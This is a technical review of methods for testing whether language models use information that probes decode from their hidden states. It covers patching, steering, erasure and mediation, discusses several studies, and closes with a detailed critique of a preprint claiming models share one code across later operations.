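| Shai and colleagues: belief states | Some states share the same next-token prediction; text not excluded | Linear recovery, in one process only from several layers together | Next-token training can preserve differences that appear only later |
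| Dong and colleagues: six properties of the reply | First token doesn't determine the property; random guessing as baseline | Above guessing on all four classification tasks | Prompt states predict the reply, possibly through the content of the prompt |
| Kirin: success of the answer | No stated answer; same-question pairs; fine-tuned text reader | 0.758 AUROC; correct answer scored higher in 74% of pairs | Early reasoning shows signs of success beyond difficulty, largely visible in the text |
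| Zur and colleagues: distribution of final answers | Another model's states on the same text; no new questions | Loss 0.11 against 0.19 | Llama's own states predict its answers better on ten questions; the reason is open |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues: later tokens and states | Comparison across distances and tasks; no text baseline | Fast decline in a grammar, little in path-finding; probes inconclusive | The horizon depends on the task |
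| Silva and colleagues: later status of a program | Separate tasks for testing; shuffled labels; persistence not excluded | 0.55 and 0.65 AUROC at 25 steps | States predict later status, possibly because it seldom changes |

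## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Suppose a probe on the last token of prefix Q decodes B=5, and the model then answers the addition instruction with 8. The model may still not have used the decoded value to produce that answer. Later layers may never read the part of the vector that the probe reads, or the probe may do a calculation that the model didn't do. The probe may also detect a feature that accompanies the one the model uses. The model may also store B in several places and use a different copy, such as the one at the token where the prompt sets B.

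### Information that the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one network, the probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent when the same network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

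The automatic method that sorted the verbs by tense was only about 89 per cent accurate on sentences with known labels, so some present-tense verbs probably remained. But much of the information about tense came from the word vectors the networks started with, which other researchers had already trained on general text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on a network trained on the full data fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent.

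A language model may also keep track of recent numbers because its general training included other kinds of text where that helps. Finding B in its hidden state therefore doesn't show that it will use that copy of B for the addition.

### Which answers should change

To find out, a researcher has to alter the hidden state and observe the output. If the claim is about later behaviour, the alteration should change the response to the later operation but not the current answer. Suppose we alter the state after Q so that it encodes B=1 instead of B=5. Without the alteration, the model reports 3 for A and answers the addition instruction with 8.

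| Report A | Add B to A, then report A | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | The altered state affects the later response through B |
| 3 | 8 | The model ignores this copy of B or also has it elsewhere, or the intervention failed |
| 1 | 2 | The intervention changed A as well as B |
| 1 | 8 | The altered state affects the current answer, but the addition takes its inputs from elsewhere |

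Only the top row meets the criterion. The result in the bottom row can occur when someone overwrites the final layer's output, because later tokens never attend to it.

The later response also has to change in the predicted way. An unpredicted answer, such as 7, may only mean that the intervention damaged the state. Using several values of B makes the test stricter, because general damage is unlikely to produce all the predicted answers. For example, if the altered states encode 0, 2 and 6, the answers should be 3, 5 and 9.

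The model's confidence can change while its most likely answer stays the same, so it is better to measure the divergence for both responses and to decide in advance how large a change in the current answer is acceptable. Finding no statistically significant change is not enough, since a small test might miss a large side effect.

### Erasing the property

Erasure can control for the current answer, but using it to test whether the model relies on a property requires feeding the altered state back into the model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's last layer. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the altered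 states. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Words right, unaltered (%) | Random directions removed (%) | Property erased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

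The probe could detect where phrases start, but erasing this information did not harm word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much erasing the property affected word prediction.

In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word. The test covers only the last step of the computation, and the researchers suggest that earlier layers may already have processed the boundaries.

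A second control checks whether erasure removed more than the intended property. The researchers gave the erased label back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. For part of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3 per cent. For grammatical relations between words, it recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so erasure, which had taken out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, had evidently removed other information too. Removing 738 random dimensions instead left accuracy at 12.3 per cent, close to the 7.1 per cent after erasure, so the random control could barely distinguish the effect of losing this property from the effect of losing that many dimensions.

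In a register study, the random control should match the size of the change as well as the number of directions. The directions that encode B may carry much more activity than random ones, so removing them could do more damage even if the model didn't use B.

### Patching between matched pairs

If the model uses B for addition, erasing B should make it worse at addition, but the researcher can't predict which answer it will give. Patching allows a specific prediction. The researcher saves the hidden state after P, where B is 1, runs the model on Q, and replaces Q's state at the same layer and position with the saved one. If the model's answer to the addition instruction changes from 8 to 4, the patched state affected that answer. P and Q have the same wording and the same value of A, so the patch changes little besides B.

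Several controls take almost no extra work. Patching in a state from another prefix with A=3 and B=5 should leave the answer at 8. Patching only the final layer should have no effect on the addition. Patching every layer at every position from the token that sets B onwards is equivalent to running P, so if the answer isn't 4, the code is wrong.

A patch at one layer may also miss an effect. Tokens in the later instruction also attend to the recorded position at lower layers, where Q's original vectors remain, and layers above the patch can retrieve B again from earlier in the prompt. Researchers therefore often patch several layers together.

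Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, combined probing and patching on problems much like the registers. A prompt such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?" requires the model to find B before A, and the model writes out its steps. Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing, linear probes recovered the value of B about half the time, far more often than random guessing among ten digits. But patching the part of the prompt that sets B hardly changed the value the model wrote for B, while patching the equation just before that value in the written steps did change it.

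The model did not depend on the partial result in the prompt. But the researchers kept the text of the written steps fixed, so the model could recalculate B from the "2+3" it had just copied. The result might differ for a model that had to answer immediately. In other model families, the prompt had a weak effect on the written value.

*StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two prompts for the same question, one asking which option is correct and the other asking which options are incorrect. Both prompts end with a new token that has no trained meaning, and the researchers swap the hidden-state vectors at that token between the two runs. They choose which layers to swap by how clearly the vectors differ between the two prompts, not by the effect on accuracy.

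| Model and test | "Which is correct?", before and after the swap (%) | "Which are incorrect?", before and after the swap (%) | Overlap of correctly answered questions, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, general knowledge | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medicine | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, general knowledge | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 |
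| GLM-4-9B, medicine | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 |

Swapping the vectors at the last ordinary token instead hardly changed the output. Setting the vectors to zero or replacing them with random ones changed it much more than the swap did. The effect therefore depends on both where the vectors are replaced and what replaces them.

It is less clear what the patch transfers. On the general knowledge test, patching in states from the "correct" prompt raised GLM-4-9B's accuracy on the "incorrect" prompt to 72.4 per cent. This was higher than the 66.5 per cent it scored on the "correct" prompt itself, so the patch can't simply have copied the other run's answers. Swapping states between two wordings of the same prompt would show whether the difference in framing matters. Gao and colleagues also measured only the answer to the present question, so the study doesn't test whether a state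 can affect a later response without changing the current answer.

### Steering along the probe's direction

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Let u·h be a probe's reading of A and v·h its reading of B. Adding a multiple of v changes the reading of B, but it also changes the reading of A unless u and v are at right angles. Removing the overlap solves this:

$$v_\perp = v - \frac{u\cdot v}{u\cdot u}\,u, \qquad h' = h - 4\,\frac{v_\perp}{v_\perp\cdot v_\perp}$$

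For Q, the reading of B falls from 5 to 1 and the reading of A stays at 3. The researcher still has to run both instructions, because the model may not use the state the way the probe does.

A probe's weights can also be a poor steering direction. Suppose one activation contains B plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first. Steering along its weights changes both activations, although only one contains B. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids this problem by using average states instead of probe weights.

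Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered models as they wrote stories, using probes that predicted whether the next event would change the relations between characters. In separate conditions, they added the probe's direction to the hidden state at every step, subtracted it, added a random direction of the same length, or left the state unchanged. In OLMo-3.1-32B, with 100 stories per condition, the share of such events rose and fell as intended at the two highest strengths. In a pilot study with Gemma-4-31B, they saw no comparable control even though their probes worked about as well, so accurate probes evidently don't guarantee effective steering.

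The effective strengths were 16 and 32 times the standard deviation of the states along that direction, and some of the stories became worse. The direction can therefore influence what OLMo writes, but ordinary states may never vary enough along it to have that effect.

### Checking what the intervention altered

If an intervention has no effect on the model's behaviour, the researcher needs to know whether it changed the hidden state as planned. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes two scores for this. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changes the target property, and selectivity measures how well it preserves other properties. Their harmonic mean, called reliability, is low if either score is low, so an intervention that does nothing has low reliability even though it is perfectly selective.

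*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses separate validation probes to calculate these scores. If such a probe gives another property the distribution p before the intervention and p′ after it, then

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p'_i - p_i|}{\max\{1-\min_i p_i,\ \max_i p_i\}}$$

The denominator is the largest possible change. If the probabilities of two values of A move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. If completeness is 0.9, reliability is then 0.77.

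More powerful methods may score higher on completeness and lower on selectivity. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), they can cause "collateral damage", which makes it hard to tell why the model's behaviour changed. These scores measure only what probes can read from the altered state, so even a reliability of 1 doesn't show that the model uses the property. But high completeness makes it less likely that a null result comes from a failed intervention.

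### Blocking one route

Patching can show that a state affects the later response, but not how much of the usual effect passes through it. To estimate this, the researcher changes B in the prompt and measures the total effect on the response. The researcher then makes the same change but holds the recorded state at its old value, which blocks that route. The mediated fraction is

$$\frac{\text{total effect} - \text{blocked effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

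Suppose the model answers the addition instruction with 8 at probability 0.1 after P and 0.9 after Q, and otherwise with 4. When P's state replaces Q's at the recorded position, the probability of 8 after Q falls to 0.75. In log-odds, the total effect is 4.39 and the blocked effect is 3.30, so 25 per cent of the effect passes through the recorded state. In probabilities, the effects are 0.8 and 0.65, and the fraction is 19 per cent. Because the fraction depends on the scale, a study should choose the scale in advance.

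As a control, the researcher can block a similar number of positions that shouldn't carry B, which should give a fraction near zero. The researcher needs to leave out pairs with a tiny total effect, because dividing by it makes the fraction unstable. The fraction therefore can't be used for the current answer, on which B should have no effect. For the current answer, the researcher can instead report the undivided change caused by blocking.

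### Whether a model keeps its states up to date

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model updates a complete record of the situation as it reads, then simply looks up the answer there when a question comes. The test uses stories about objects in seven boxes. Each story puts objects into boxes, removes them or moves them, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

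They trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's hidden state at that final "the". Probes that predicted the location of every object were right less than 30 per cent of the time for objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Other probes easily identified which objects the text had mentioned, so some general information was readable. Probing at the full stop before the question worked no better than probing at the final word.

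Tang and colleagues then tested whether the model works through the changes to the box one by one in successive layers. If it did, the earlier contents of the box should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Probes for the earlier contents showed no such pattern. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once the text specifies which box to report.

Failed linear probes can't prove that the hidden states lack a complete record, but patching results support that conclusion. The researchers took a hidden state from a story with different objects in a different order and patched it into the original run. Patching in the middle layers made the model name the objects at the corresponding places in the original story, so the patched state carried the places to look rather than the objects' names.

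This matters for choosing where to probe, because a model can answer a later question about any box even if no single hidden state before the question gives a readable account of all of them. Surprisingly, when an object is removed from a box, the model marks it as one not to name, regardless of the box. The researchers predicted that this would cause errors, found them in the model's answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the mark.

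### Predicting what a patch will do

A probe can also predict the result of an intervention. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* takes hidden states from a model's written reasoning and patches each into a second run, where the model must answer the same question immediately. A state counts as "recovering" if the second run gives the right answer. On average, 17 per cent of states were recovering in Llama-3.1-8B and 28 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

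On held-out questions from 25 tasks, linear probes predicted which states would recover the answer with average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80. They worked even on a set of arithmetic problems that Llama almost never solved without written reasoning. Probes trained on one task also beat chance on another in 587 of 600 combinations.

This target describes what happens after someone changes the model's state, unlike a forecast of the present run. The original run may not have used the state in the same way. The patches were in late layers, where a state that is about to produce the answer as its next word may also produce it in the second run. A probe could then succeed by detecting that the model is about to give the answer.

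For each question, the paper also computes a direction by subtracting half of the average failed state from the average recovering state. Turning the second run's hidden state to point in that direction raised mean accuracy from 46 to 85 per cent in Llama and from 52 to 86 per cent in Qwen. With written reasoning, Llama scored 69 per cent and Qwen 77 per cent.

These figures should be interpreted cautiously because the method uses the right answer to decide which states count as recovering. Written reasoning would also score higher if someone tried it many times and kept only the attempts that matched the answer key. The improvement disappeared when the researchers averaged the directions over a whole task. The experiment shows that a state can lead the model to the right answer, but not that the model could find that state without help.

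### States that no prompt produces

All these tests put the model in a state it didn't reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such a state can easily differ from every natural one. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. Combining the first coordinate of the state (r, 0) with the second coordinate of the state (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. They prove a similar result for most other shapes, and found that three common methods produced divergent states in practice.

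Patching a whole vector avoids this problem at the patched position, since some prompt produced that vector. But the combination of positions may still be unnatural. After the patch from P to Q, the last token indicates that B is 1 while the token that sets B still indicates 5.

A departure from natural hidden states is harmless for most purposes if it doesn't affect the rest of the model's computation. It is a problem if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real prompts, because the intervention can then produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues partly address this by training interventions to stay closer to natural states, which they did without losing accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter model.

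Another reply is to measure how far the altered states depart from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered states in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, and describes this as within natural variation. However, 95 per cent of natural pairs had a similarity above 0.997, so a value just over 0.99 would be unusual. The paper's other check is more convincing. The same interventions moved the states about as far at the next token but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence there, whereas general disruption would probably have affected confidence in both cases.

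### Subspaces that take the wrong route

Researchers often want to patch only the part of a state that encodes one variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction such that swapping two states' components along it produces the answers that a proposed algorithm predicts. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed through a normally dormant pathway.

Two activations are enough to show how. The first is 1 when B is 5 and −1 when B is 1, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the answer, but is 0 for every real prompt. Suppose we patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1), from a state with B=5 to one with B=1:

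$$(-1,\,0) + (1,\,1) = (0,\,1)$$

The second activation is now 1, so the answer changes, even though the model reads nothing about B from either activation. This change could be mistaken for evidence that the model reads B from this direction. Patching the whole state gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the answer. If a partial patch changes the answer but patching the whole state does not, the model may not be reading B from the patched direction.

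Other researchers dispute how often this happens in real models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the question testable by adding hidden routes to four language models. The routes stay inactive on all ordinary test prompts, so the models' answers don't change. Switching the routes off after an intervention shows whether its success depended on them.

In one task, the model must continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". When the researchers ran DAS on models with the more visible kinds of hidden route, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes relied mainly on these routes. The share was lower when the task was to match a verb to its subject, ranging from under 1 per cent in some GPT-2 tests to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. A method that searches for any direction with the right effect can therefore find the wrong mechanism.

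Measuring how far the altered states were from natural ones did not identify these cases. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures picked out the false successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. The states that worked through a hidden route tended to be closer to natural states than the others were.

Liu and Chen did better by looking at later layers. They reran each intervention while keeping every later unit within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. That measure had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden route pushed individual units outside their usual range. When each unit stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

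They also applied the test to the original models. At most 0.8 per cent of successful patches and other standard interventions depended on units outside their usual range. But when they prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on verb agreement depended on such units. These results are only partly reassuring about ordinary patching, because in the models with added routes, the same test missed at least 97 per cent of false successes in which each unit stayed within its range.

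In a register study, it makes sense to patch the whole state between matched pairs before searching for a smaller subspace. If the search is necessary, penalising unusual activity in later layers can help. In GPT-2, this penalty cut the share of pronoun successes that relied on hidden routes from nearly all to under 5 per cent. It helped less when the researchers barred DAS from the directions the model really uses. The penalty then made pronoun successes rarer, but at least 92 per cent of those that remained still relied mainly on hidden routes when the routes were of the more visible kinds.

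### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Some methods first transform the state with a neural network, swap the part that supposedly encodes B, and then reverse the transformation. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues argued that, given certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible transformation can align any network with any algorithm. If every prompt has its own state, the transformation can learn which state leads to which answer, then output a state that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The success then comes from the transformation, much as a large probe can add two registers that the model never added.

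Restricting the method to linear transformations removes much of this freedom, but it doesn't prevent the problem with dormant routes, which can arise with a single direction. The intervention should also work on new register values and new templates. As a control, the same transformation can also be fitted to a model with random weights, or to a wrong algorithm such as subtraction. If it succeeds equally well there, its success with addition is not evidence about the trained model.

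### When another route takes over

A model may use a state even if changing that state alone has no effect, because the same information may be available elsewhere. Suppose the model answers 8 if B=5 is available at either the last token or the token that sets B. Blocking either route alone leaves the answer at 8, so the mediated fraction for each is zero, but blocking both changes the answer to 4.

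If the model instead needs both copies of B to agree, blocking either route changes the answer. The mediated fractions are then 100 per cent each and add up to 200 per cent, so mediated fractions are not shares of a fixed total.

Later parts of the model can also compensate for damage that an intervention causes. Liu and Chen note that this affects their test, because restricting some units may change what others do. Researchers can check for this by blocking routes separately and then together. In the register example, they can patch only the last token, then only the token that sets B, and then both.

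## A full experiment on states with the same answer and different futures

In a July 2026 preprint, Ma and colleagues describe an experiment that combines matched current answers, later operations and interventions. They asked whether a state contains what a later operation needs and, more ambitiously, whether the model uses the same code for different operations. A model that may have to report A, add B to it or compare the two could prepare something different for each instruction, or it could keep one compact code that it uses for all of them. They call such a shared code a "hidden API", after the interfaces that let different programs use the same data, and they conclude that the models they tested have one.

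### Tasks and operations

The full analysis covers two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, and three families of generated tasks. Relation tasks describe a graph, such as which objects are to the left of others. Program tasks describe registers like A and B. Proof tasks give premises and rules from which a conclusion may follow. The three families together supply 10,600 prefixes for training, 2,280 for validation and 3,020 for testing.

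Some tests use the four held-out operations in each family. Others use new two- and three-step combinations of operations, or new templates. In the hardest test, the researchers trained on two families and tested on the third.

Matched pairs and random renaming guard against shortcuts, and the renaming sharply lowered the scores of surface-form probes. But Ma and colleagues don't say how many prefixes belong to matched pairs. They also give no score for a predictor given only the current answer, although they recommend that baseline in their supplement.

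### Four codes compete

An encoder turns each hidden state into a code of 64 numbers, and a second network rebuilds an approximate state from the code. The four candidates differ in how the code may depend on the later operation.

| Code | How it works | Components | Parameters for Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | One encoder for all operations | 1 | 98,000 |
| Separate | Its own encoder for each type of operation | 6 | 98,000 |
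| Mixture | Several encoders, weighted according to the operation | 4 | 103,000 |
| Distributed | Many encoders, with no single bottleneck | 16 | 2.5 million |

For prefix Q, a shared code has to hold both A=3 and B=5, because the encoder doesn't have access to the instruction that follows. Separate codes for each instruction could hold 3 for "report A" and 8 for the addition.

The winner is the code with the shortest sequential description, which rewards codes that learn quickly to predict the later responses and charges them for complexity. To qualify, a code must also keep the signature distance between original and rebuilt states below a threshold in every family. The gain from sharing is

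$$\text{gain} = \min(L_{\text{separate}},\,L_{\text{mixture}},\,L_{\text{distributed}}) - L_{\text{shared}}$$

where L is the description length in nats.

| Code | Qwen: length | Qwen: mean distance | Llama: length | Llama: mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.292 | 0.341 | 1.187 | 0.328 |
| Separate | 1.508 | 0.343 | 1.481 | 0.331 |
| Mixture | 1.672 | 0.349 | 1.594 | 0.336 |
| Distributed | 1.981 | 0.352 | 1.863 | 0.339 |

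The gain is 0.216 nats on Qwen (95 per cent interval 0.161 to 0.278) and 0.294 on Llama (0.208 to 0.391). On held-out families it shrinks to 0.184 and 0.271. The order of the codes stays the same on those families and under four definitions of the model's output. Four further models, used only to check the direction of the effect, also showed a positive gain.

The distances differ by at most 0.011 within a model, so the claim is only that the shared code preserves about as much as the others while using fewer resources.

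### Problems with the description lengths

The published numbers don't add up as described. Ma and colleagues charge 0.02 for each of the code's 64 dimensions and 0.05 for each gate, a component that decides how much weight an encoder gets. The dimensions alone cost

$$0.02 \times 64 = 1.28$$

This charge would leave 0.012 nats for everything else in Qwen's total of 1.292, and it exceeds Llama's whole total of 1.187, so it must enter the total on some other scale.

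That scale could change the ranking. At the stated rate, the penalty for the distributed code's 16 gates is 0.8 nats, which is more than its disadvantage against the shared code (0.689 nats on Qwen and 0.676 on Llama). The paper gives only totals, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from worse predictions and how much from the penalty.

This can't explain the main gap, because the separate codes have no gates, but the matching of parameters might. Qwen's states have 1,536 numbers, so a linear encoder from these to 64 numbers takes 98,304 parameters, which fits the reported size of the shared code. The six separate encoders have the same total. If they split it equally, each has about 16,400 parameters, enough for a full linear map to only 10 or 11 numbers. Ma and colleagues mention adjusting internal widths to match the budgets but give no details. If the adjustment restricted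 the separate codes, the restriction accounts for part of their extra length.

The confidence intervals should also be interpreted cautiously. The paper describes resampling whole task families, and the main comparison has three. Drawing three families with replacement gives only ten different combinations, even over 10,000 draws. The paper acknowledges that having so few families limits precision.

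Even a sound gap in description length would not establish what the model does. Suppose the state stores B twice, and the model uses one copy for addition and the other for comparison. A shared encoder can read the same copy for both operations and learn where it is from both sets of examples, while separate encoders each learn only from their own set. The shared code would then be shorter even though the model uses a different copy for each operation. Ma and colleagues agree that a short description can't show what the original network reads, which is why they also ran interventions.

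### How much the rebuilt states preserve

The shared code's mean signature distance is 0.341 on Qwen and 0.328 on Llama. If these values are in nats, the maximum possible distance is 0.693, and the 90/10 reversal between P and Q gives a distance of 0.368. On average, responses from a rebuilt state would then be almost as far from the original responses as responses after P are from those after Q. The code is meant to keep such prefixes apart, so this would be poor fidelity.

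The figures allow milder interpretations. Ma and colleagues don't state the unit of the distance, and 0.341 bits would be only 0.236 nats, equivalent to an 83/17 reversal. The distance can also be large when the most likely answer stays the same. If the original state gives an answer with probability 1, and the rebuilt state gives it with probability 0.3 and spreads the rest thinly over other tokens, the distance is 0.342 nats. Ma and colleagues report in the supplement that the shared code reached a task accuracy near 97 per cent in training, which would fit this case, but they don't define that accuracy. Reporting how often the original and rebuilt states produce the same answer would help to show whether a milder interpretation is right.

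The distance also needs reference points, such as its value for repeat runs and after replacing each original state with the average state or with a state from another prefix that has the same current answer. The codes would have preserved very little if the average state gave 0.36, but a good deal if it gave 0.65. The paper reports no such comparison.

The distance measure may hardly respond to the choice of code. On Qwen, the distributed code has about 25 times as many parameters as the shared one, yet its distance is slightly larger. Across both models and all four codes, the mean distances range from 0.328 to 0.352. Ma and colleagues show that the codes' distances are equivalent within a margin of 0.02, but the codes would also pass this test if all four had lost most of the information. The fidelity threshold was meant to rule this out, but the paper doesn't give its value.

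### The worst-family value

For Qwen, Ma and colleagues report in the main results that the shared code's distance in its worst family is 0.358 (interval 0.341 to 0.372). In the supplement, they give approximate means of 0.31 for relation tasks, 0.335 for program tasks and 0.395 for proof tasks. The worst family's distance can't be smaller than the distance for proof tasks, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

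The supplement doesn't name the model behind the family means. Llama can't account for them, since its worst-family value is lower still, at 0.344. Weighting the three means by the number of test prefixes gives

$$\frac{1200\times0.31 + 1080\times0.335 + 740\times0.395}{3020} = 0.340$$

which is very close to Qwen's reported mean of 0.341. The family means therefore fit the main results, and the worst-family value is the one that doesn't.

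The difference could decide whether the shared code qualifies, because a threshold between 0.358 and 0.395 would reject it. It also affects the evidence on transfer. When the researchers left proof tasks out of training, the shared code's distance on them was 0.401, which is only 0.006 higher than 0.395 but 0.043 higher than 0.358. The separate codes did worse on the same test, at 0.448.

### Moving a code from one prompt to another

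In the transplant experiments, Ma and colleagues took the code from one prompt, the donor, and inserted it into the model's run on another, the base. Target correctness is the share of cases in which the output shows the donor's relation or update. Locality is the share of unrelated items that keep their base values. Copy preservation is 1 minus the rate at which irrelevant donor content, such as a name, appears in the output.

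| Score | Shared code | Separate codes | Mixture | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target correctness | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Locality | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Copy preservation | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Average of the three | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The target correctness of 0.91 is the paper's best evidence that the shared code can control later behaviour. It also counts against the most pessimistic interpretation of the signature distances, that the code has lost nearly all its information, because such a code could not transfer the donor's relation to a new prompt.

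However, the researchers matched donors and bases on task family, difficulty and output length, among other things, but not on the current answer. The transplants therefore don't isolate the case that motivates the study, in which the later response changes while the current answer stays the same. The researchers also describe a score for whether one donor code works with several unseen operations, which would be the most direct test of sharing, but they don't report its value.

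The average of the three scores is misleading. An intervention that does nothing gets 0 for target correctness and 1 for each of the other two scores, for an average of 0.67. That is higher than the averages for the mixture and the distributed code. It is also higher than the 0.53 that the shared code gets with matched random donors, so scoring above this control doesn't show that an intervention works.

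The shared code averages 0.78 with donors from another task family and 0.88 with donors from the same family. Ma and colleagues call the cross-family transfer much weaker, and in one passage near random, but 0.78 is much closer to 0.88 than to 0.53. They don't give target correctness for each kind of donor, so it isn't clear what carries over. The supplement's breakdown of failures lists errors on unrelated items at about 4 per cent and donor copying at about 3 per cent, but the table implies 12 and 15 per cent.

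The code also has limited capacity. Interventions succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the code had to distinguish one or two classes of states, about 75 per cent with eight classes and about 50 per cent with 32. For comparison, two registers with values from 0 to 9 have 100 possible states.

### Blocking the paths

A transplanted code may influence the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. To test for this, Ma and colleagues blocked paths from earlier layers (mostly 11 to 18) to later ones (mostly 22 to 26). The 25 paths associated with the shared code mediated 0.749 of the target effect on average, compared with 0.150 for 25 null paths matched for features such as layer distance, activation size and sensitivity to patching.

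The way the researchers chose the paths may explain part of this gap. They kept a path only if blocking it reduced the effect and restoring the code brought the effect back. Paths chosen because blocking them had a large effect will tend to show a large effect when measured on the same examples. The researchers fixed the selection threshold on validation data, but they don't say whether they chose and measured the paths on different examples. If they used different examples, the result is good evidence that the model's later layers depend on these paths.

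### Models built with a known code

To check whether their method favours shared codes, Ma and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers whose internal routes they had designed. They tested the method on four models for each kind of code. The method was not given the designs, and it classified 14 of the 16 models correctly. The two it misclassified both had separate routes, and it labelled one as a mixture and the other as shared.

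One of the 12 models without a shared code was wrongly classified as "shared", an error rate of 8.3 per cent. The researchers had aimed for less than 5 per cent, and they record the criterion as only partly met. With so few models, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.2 to 38 per cent. Even with no errors, the upper limit would have been about 26 per cent, so the test was too small to show that the target had been met.

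The pattern of errors is a bigger concern. In Qwen and Llama, the closest rival to a shared code is separate codes, and the method mislabelled two of the four models that really had separate routes. The test shows that the method doesn't always return "shared", but it gives little assurance that the method can distinguish shared from separate codes, which the main result depends on.

### Output directions and J-space

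The recovered code might only be a set of directions that influence the output, so Ma and colleagues compared it with other representations at layer 19 of Qwen. They used a transplantation score but don't define its scale.

| Representation | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| J-space | 82 |
| Shared code | 80 |
| Learned sparse features | 62 |
| Directions that most affect the current output | 54 |
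| Random directions | 41 |

The shared code scores about 26 points higher than the directions that most affect the current output. This is some evidence that it contains more than the current answer, since a code that contained only the current answer should do no better than those directions.

J-space comes from work that Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, describes its construction. For each layer ℓ, the method estimates how a small change in a hidden state affects the final-layer states at the same position and at later ones, and averages over many texts:

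$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here L is the final layer, and t and t′ are positions. Multiplying this matrix by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the state along a token's direction makes that token more likely, on average, now or later. The J-space part of a state is its closest approximation that combines a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights.

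J-space is thus also aligned with the output, but the average includes future output. Future output may contribute little to the average in practice, because *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the measured effects are concentrated where the two positions are close together.

Some of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments test the kind of reuse that interests Ma and colleagues. For example, swapping the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. One representation can evidently serve several questions, but not reliably. *J-Space* reports that such swaps gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength.

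Ma and colleagues conclude that their code and J-space are practically equivalent because they describe the difference as non-significant under an equivalence test. But a significant result establishes equivalence in such a test, so their wording leaves the outcome unclear. They also give no equivalence margin for this comparison and don't explain how they constructed J-space for Qwen.

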